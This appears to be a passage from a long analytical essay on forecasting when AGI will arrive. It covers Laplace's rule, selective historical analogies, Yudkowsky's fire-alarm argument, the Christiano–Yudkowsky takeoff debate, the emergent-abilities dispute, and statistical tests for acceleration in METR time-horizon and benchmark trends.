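The problem remains even for people who look only at AI. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened. After *n* trials without a success, the chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is:

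*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

One person might treat each year of AI research since 1956 as a trial. Another might treat each unit of research effort as a trial, because the field is far larger now than it was in 1956. Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have put in 70 units so far and will put in twice as much over the next decade. If AGI hasn't arrived yet, the rule gives:

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Trials in the next decade | Chance of AGI in the next decade |
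|---|---|---|---|
| A year of research | 70 | 10 | 12% |
| A unit of research effort | 70 | 140 | 66% |

Both choices are defensible. Counting years ignores the growth of the field, while counting effort assumes that the thousandth researcher contributes as much as the first. The rule doesn't show which is better, so a person who already expects AGI soon can easily choose to count effort, and a sceptic can choose to count years. Yudkowsky notes that statistics from a thousand Earths might show whether a computer's victory at the board game Go reliably comes ten years before AGI, but we have only one Earth, and AGI hasn't been built on it yet.

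### Which stories people remember

People retell the stories of Wright and Rutherford because flight and nuclear power worked, but they rarely retell stories of experts who correctly dismissed perpetual-motion machines.

Suppose experts dismiss 1,000 ideas as hopeless and ten of them succeed within a decade. A historian of those ten successes would find a mistaken expert in every case, even though the experts were right about 99% of the ideas. The famous stories show that successful ideas often had doubters, but a forecaster needs to know how often doubted ideas succeed.

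Sceptics can choose examples that favour their side too, by remembering Simon and Minsky and forgetting forecasts that came true or were too cautious. Whether forecasts seem to be moving later or earlier also depends on which dates are compared. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* criticises forecasters for repeatedly postponing AGI, citing Metaculus, whose estimate moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds that estimates have generally moved earlier. Between surveys in 2022 and 2023, AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047.

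In January 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, described how forecasts of the time until AGI had shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, and then lengthened past where they had started. An account that begins in 2022 can therefore show AGI getting rapidly closer and still be compatible with one that covers only the later part of 2025 and shows it receding.

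### The record of AI forecasts

A study of all the forecasts, good and bad, avoids some of this selection. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the experts' predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. This is a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it, though it doesn't show that the predictions whose dates hadn't yet passed are wrong.

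Experts' answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences in 2015, one group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Another group, asked about every *occupation*, gave the same chance within 121 years. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the researchers were producing numbers without a real model behind them. A reader of his essay suggested instead that the second group, which had first given dates for several individual occupations, may have felt that "all occupations" had to come later than any of them. The difference persisted in the 2023 survey, where the median date for automating all labour was 2116, 69 years after the median for outperforming people at every task.

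More recent forecasts have often underestimated how soon AI would do particular tasks. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, about nine years before the date forecast on Metaculus. Yudkowsky describes a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. One was confident that AI wouldn't reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can work out what a pronoun refers to. Results were then at 50% to 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%. The prediction seems to have held, but not for long, because language models passed 90% in 2019.

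No simple correction works for all these errors. Simon expected computer chess to take ten years and it took forty, so someone in 1997 might have decided to multiply AI forecasts by four. The same multiplier would have been badly wrong for the Riemann hypothesis. Forecasts of AGI are even harder to correct, because none has come true and the size of their error is unknown.

### The fire-alarm argument

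Yudkowsky's essay uses this history to argue against waiting for a clear sign that AGI is close. He starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps mainly by letting everyone know it is now acceptable to leave.

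He predicts that AGI will have no such alarm. There may be signs that AGI is close, but people will always be able to argue about what they mean. After each impressive result, some will say that the task turned out to be easier than expected, as they did after computers beat the best chess players, and sometimes they will be right. He concludes that people who think AGI could be dangerous should start working on the problem now.

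This prediction has held up well so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since largely managed them, but there was no agreement that AGI was about to arrive. Brockman's announcement that it had arrived didn't produce agreement either.

Yudkowsky also expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. One of his readers compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20, so a forecast that never changes can be correct. Forecasts should behave this way if AGI depends on a single unpredictable insight, but if it depends on fixing a known list of weaknesses, the expected wait should shrink as researchers fix them. Forecasts have moved a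 lot since 2017, which fits the second case better, although Yudkowsky could reply that the end is now near.

Katja Grace (2021), who led the surveys of AI researchers, disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how people respond to danger. She points out that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant surrounded by actors stayed put even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks concern usually grows through accumulating evidence, discussion and a few people who are willing to risk embarrassment. *Beyond fire alarms*, a summary of her argument, notes that people took precautions over the ozone hole, nuclear weapons and climate change without any single moment when it became acceptable to worry.

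Grace's examples are good evidence that people can act without an alarm, but not that they will act in time. She says that the usual process doesn't look obviously adequate for AI. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky isn't about when AGI will arrive. His case for starting early depends on AGI being possible within the time that preparation would take, and flight and nuclear energy show that experts' doubts don't rule that out.

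### From analogy to experiment

In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled the electricity in his laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metal. He knew that metal points attracted electricity in the laboratory, and thought they would probably attract lightning too. He called for an experiment to find out, rather than treating the analogy as proof.

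Historical analogies can suggest what to look for in AI. Alchemy suggests looking for a reason current methods cannot do something, such as learn a job over several months. Nuclear energy suggests looking for a measurable quantity that would show whether researchers already have what they need. The AI winters suggest testing today's systems on the kinds of informal work where the programs of the 1960s got stuck.

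These comparisons can't show when AGI will arrive. It took nine years to get from Szilard's idea to a working reactor, forty from Simon's forecast to Deep Blue's victory, and centuries from the alchemists' first attempts to artificial gold. To judge which interval best fits AGI, we would need to know what is still missing and how hard it is to find, which the analogies can't show.

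## Whether progress is steady or sudden

How long it takes to find what AI still lacks depends partly on whether AI keeps improving at its recent rate. People often call AI progress sudden, but they can mean at least four things:

- **A jump:** a measure moves in one step well beyond where its earlier trend would have put it. This is a discontinuity.
- **A faster rate:** the measure rises more steeply from some date onward, with or without a jump.
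- **A threshold of usefulness:** a system becomes good enough for a purpose it used to be useless for.
- **Surprise:** people didn't expect the result.

The same history can be steady in one of these senses and sudden in another. Suppose a job has 20 steps, all of them must succeed, and errors are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* completes the job with probability *p*^20. Here are three versions of an invented system:

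| | Accuracy per step | Errors per 100 steps | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 0.80 | 20 | 1% |
| Second version | 0.95 | 5 | 36% |
| Third version | 0.99 | 1 | 82% |

Someone who counts errors per step sees steady progress, since each version makes a quarter or a fifth as many errors as the one before. But a company that needs four jobs in five to succeed finds the first two versions useless and the third useful. A person who tried only the first and third versions would probably be astonished by the improvement.

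Surprise is the least informative of the four, because it depends on what people expected as well as on what AI did. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters, but their surprise doesn't show whether AI's mathematical ability jumped in November or had been rising steadily while they paid too little attention.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. In one example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached about 13 billion parameters, and then did much better. Nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. This raised the possibility that dangerous abilities could also appear without warning.

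Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring rules had produced the jumps. An arithmetic answer, for example, usually counts only if every digit is right. When they measured how far each answer was from the correct one, scores improved smoothly with model size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. They could also make image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh enough rule.

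This is a strong argument against treating every jump in a score as a sudden change inside the model. But a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the jump in usefulness can be real even if the underlying improvement is gradual. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that, even under continuous scoring rules, models stayed at the level of guessing on some tests until they could predict text well enough. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) found in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that such jumps gradually disappear as models train on the kind of task in the test.

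The scoring rule therefore explains many of the early examples, but probably not all of them. A forecaster who knew the accuracy per step could predict the rise in completed jobs, but in practice researchers often find the right smooth measure only after the rise has happened. The original dispute was also about making models larger, whereas much of the progress since 2024 has come from training them to reason.

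### Jumps in older technologies

AI Impacts, the group behind Grace's surveys of AI researchers, looked for jumps in the history of technology. It sized each one in years of earlier progress:

size of jump = (new value − value the old trend predicted) / old progress per year

Suppose a speed record stands at 100 km/h and has been rising by 2 km/h a year. The trend predicts 102 km/h for next year, but a new machine reaches 142. That is 40 km/h above the trend, or 20 years of progress at the old rate. If the record had instead been rising by 2% a year, the same machine would be only about 17 years ahead of the trend, so the size of the jump depends on the curve that the researcher fits to past records.

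*Discontinuous progress in history* (AI Impacts, 2020) covers 37 trends and identifies ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead, plus five that clearly put one between ten and a hundred years ahead. One of the ten was the first nuclear weapons, which equaled roughly 7,000 years of earlier progress in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. AI Impacts found no clear jump in the energy released per dollar, though its cost data were weak. Whether the bomb was a discontinuity may therefore depend on whether progress is measured by weight or by cost.

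AI Impacts found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but this can't serve as a base rate for technology in general. AI Impacts was looking for discontinuities, and many of its cases came from people's suggestions of events that might qualify, so a random sample of trends would probably contain fewer. Many of the trends also lasted for decades or centuries, so the chance of a jump in any one year was much smaller. On the other hand, every technology has many measures, and somebody who checks enough of them will probably find a jump in one. The study shows that large jumps happen but are uncommon, and it doesn't give the probability of one in AI.

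AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals, which works oddly for a field that moves this fast. At the seven-month doubling time that METR measured for 2019 to 2025, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon, the length of the tasks a model can complete, about 140,000 times. For a ten-year jump from a model with a five-hour horizon, its successor would have to complete tasks that take a person more than 350 years of full-time work. AI could change the world without ever making a jump that large.

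### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The best-known disagreement about whether AI progress will be sudden is between Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI with an enormous effect, somebody will build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect, because many people are competing to profit from each improvement. He therefore predicted that world output will double over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires about 19% growth a year, so people would have a very visible warning.

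Yudkowsky expected no such warning. He thought AI might have fairly little effect on the economy until a system could improve itself or act on its own, partly because regulation and habit would keep earlier systems out of most industries. He also thought smooth curves were of little help, because even if a model's errors in predicting text fall steadily, nobody knows in advance how low they must get before it can do something new. He often pointed to human evolution, in which a brain only a few times larger than a chimpanzee's led to spacecraft.

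Christiano's main complaint was that this view led to few predictions that anyone could check before the end. He and Yudkowsky debated at length in 2021 and struggled to find something to bet on, since they expected fairly similar things in the near term. They did give different odds on an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at about 8% and Yudkowsky at no less than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

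Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so it counts mildly in Yudkowsky's favour. But a steady trend steeper than Christiano expected would have produced the same medal, so the result is evidence about how fast AI was improving at mathematics, not about whether the improvement was sudden. Christiano had also given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem by then, and it didn't do so until 2026.

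The main disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is unresolved. World output hasn't come close to doubling in four years. Yudkowsky predicted this for the period before very powerful AI, but Christiano would also expect it if such AI is still some way off. Output growth can settle the disagreement only if AI becomes powerful enough to double the economy within a year, so any answer would come late.

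### How to test for a change of rate

It is easier to check whether AI has started improving faster. The usual method is to fit one straight line to the whole history, then fit separate lines before and after some date. Two lines will nearly always fit better than one, because they have more freedom. The Chow test checks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

F = ((E₁ − E₂) / 2) / (E₂ / (*n* − 4))

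E₁ is the sum of the squared errors with one line, E₂ is the sum with two, and *n* is the number of models. Suppose there are 20 models and a second line reduces the sum from 10 to 6. Then F is (4 / 2) / (6 / 16), or about 5.3. If the tester chose the date beforehand, an F above about 3.6 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this looks like a real break. But if the tester tried every date and kept the best one, a large F is more likely to occur by chance. The cutoff rises to roughly 6, and an F of 5.3 falls below it.

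*TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems' judgement about experiments with that of human experts, used a scan of this kind. It tested for a break at every model release with at least three models on each side. The largest F was in December 2025, at the release of GPT-5.2. The paper's main measure, the "compute multiplier", doubled every 14 months before then and every three months afterwards (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). That interval includes uncertainty about the date of the break, because the researchers chose the date again each time they resampled the data. Treating the date as known would have narrowed the interval to 2.3 to 4.8 months.

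A method for detecting breaks in a trend can also find one where there is none. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its method on simulated histories with no acceleration, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times (1 / 0.38) as likely when progress had accelerated as when it hadn't. An alarm would then raise the probability of acceleration from, say, 50% to 72%. On the real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast as before, just short of the researchers' threshold of a twofold change.

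### The change of rate since 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then moved the point forward and repeated the process. This method is more reliable because a curve that merely bends to fit old data will predict later data badly.

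The results favoured acceleration on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Across these three, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for models trained to reason at length and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast, so progress both jumped and sped up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best reasoning models have gained 14 index points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for other models.

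The fourth measure, from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't been training for. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures that did show acceleration are based heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The evidence that progress has been faster since 2024 is therefore good for that kind of work and much weaker for everything else.

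The size of the change depends on where the trend starts and on which tasks METR used. METR gives these doubling times for the time horizon:

| Trend starts in | Original tasks | Tasks since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The estimate in the top right uses the old results for models released before 2023, because METR didn't retest them. Kinniment and colleagues' figure of 3.6 months from November is about 110 days, so this measure shows no sign that progress has sped up again since the change in 2024. But some of their tasks were new, which alone could hide a moderate change.

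Whether progress looks steady or sudden also depends on the chart's scale. On a linear scale in hours, steady doubling always seems to have taken off recently, because the last doubling makes up half the height. A logarithmic scale shows steady doubling as a straight line, but can hide real acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, looks fairly straight on a log chart, although its annual growth rose from 3.2 times in 2024 to 4.7 times in 2025 and a rate of 8 times in early 2026.

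That acceleration could have happened without any company growing faster than before. Todd explains that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and that Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total. Suppose one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 1 and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes.

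*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) argued that an S-shaped curve fits METR's data better than an exponential one, and that progress would soon level off without another breakthrough as large as reasoning. But it compared the curves on the same data they had been fitted to, and in November horizons were still doubling every few months. The forecast can't fail unless someone says beforehand what would count as such a breakthrough, because a defender could always say that one must have happened. Real work provides better evidence for slower progress. Naam reports that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

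### A jump or a faster rate at Anthropic

The newest evidence of acceleration is METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. METR based its published estimate on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models reduced the figure to 1.4. To explain the lower figure, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

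It is also somewhat unclear whether the sudden change was a jump, a faster rate of progress, or both. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same rate before and after, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit, but found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep fits quite well. With so few models, it would be hard to distinguish that pattern from a slope nearly twice as steep with no jump.

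Forecasts depend on whether capabilities jumped once or began improving faster. A faster rate keeps adding to the lead over the earlier trend, and it could keep rising if AI's help with research is the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up far more than the index did. Capabilities also depend on computing power, so doubling their pace through better software alone would require software to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If software progress depends equally on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments, their work must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten times to allow for new ideas getting harder to find.

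By her account, one measure doubled and another changed tenfold in the same year. The tenfold figure relies on a very simple model of research. To support it, she cites Anthropic employees' estimate of a twelvefold speedup, but METR found this kind of impression unreliable in its trial with programmers.

### Cotra's January forecast

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be over 40. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours.

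Seven weeks later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she withdrew the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours. The estimate's confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she didn't rely much on the exact number. But the model had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once, and agents had written programs, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that time horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

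Her explanation of the mistake shows how much a forecast depends on which years the trend is drawn from. She had mostly relied on a rule of two doublings a year, taken from the trend since 2019. Starting from five hours in January, that trend gives about 16 hours by December. The trend since 2024 gives 43 hours, and the trend in 2025 alone gives 54.

In November, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours, close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her correction of it. The tasks were new and harder, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that forecasters shouldn't replace a forecast because of one striking result. Cotra had also wondered whether very long horizons mean much. Nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among ten people, but a month-long project usually splits into smaller pieces. If AI agents can divide up work in the same way, a system that handles two-week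 tasks might handle much longer ones with little further improvement, and its measured horizon could rise sharply.

### Scoring steady against sudden

A person who assumes steady progress can dismiss each surprising result as noise, and one who assumes sudden progress can treat every quiet month as the calm before a jump. A fairer procedure has four steps:

1. Name the measure, including the tasks, the harness and the scale.
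2. Write down what steady progress and each kind of sudden progress predict for the next result, and how large the measurement error could be.
3. Give every hypothesis some weight.
4. When the result arrives, multiply each weight by how probable that hypothesis made the result. Only then use the result to fit a new trend.

Take METR's 50% time horizon on its January 2026 tasks, starting from Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours. "Steady" means the old doubling time of seven months. "Faster rate" means 3.5 months. "Jump" means a single gain worth a year of progress at the old rate, which then continues. The hypotheses predict these horizons, in hours:

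| | After 2.5 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 6.8 | 17 | 57 |
| Faster rate | 8.7 | 57 | 614 |
| Jump | 22 | 57 | 187 |

Suppose the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and the measured horizon is typically too high or too low by a factor of two, with errors that follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Opus 4.6 came out about 2.5 months after Opus 4.5 and had a measured horizon of 12 hours. Given that result, the probabilities become 31% for steady progress, 39% for the faster rate and 29% for the jump. The result led Cotra to withdraw her forecast, but it barely helps distinguish the three hypotheses, though her other evidence may help more.

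A single measurement after one year could distinguish steady progress from a jump or a faster rate, but it could not distinguish the last two from each other. A year at double the old rate produces as much progress as a jump equal to a year's progress plus a year at the old rate. Telling them apart takes a series of results, which is why the argument about Anthropic's models is so hard to settle.

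METR's 27-hour result can't be used to score these predictions unless METR also tests Opus 4.5 on the new tasks, but it can be the starting point for the next round of predictions. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach about 86 hours by late May 2027. If it returns to doubling every seven months, it will reach about 49 hours, and if it doubles every 1.8 months, twice the recent rate, it will reach about 272 hours. Assuming the same measurement error as before, a result of 300 hours would be about five times as probable if the rate had doubled as if it had stayed the same.
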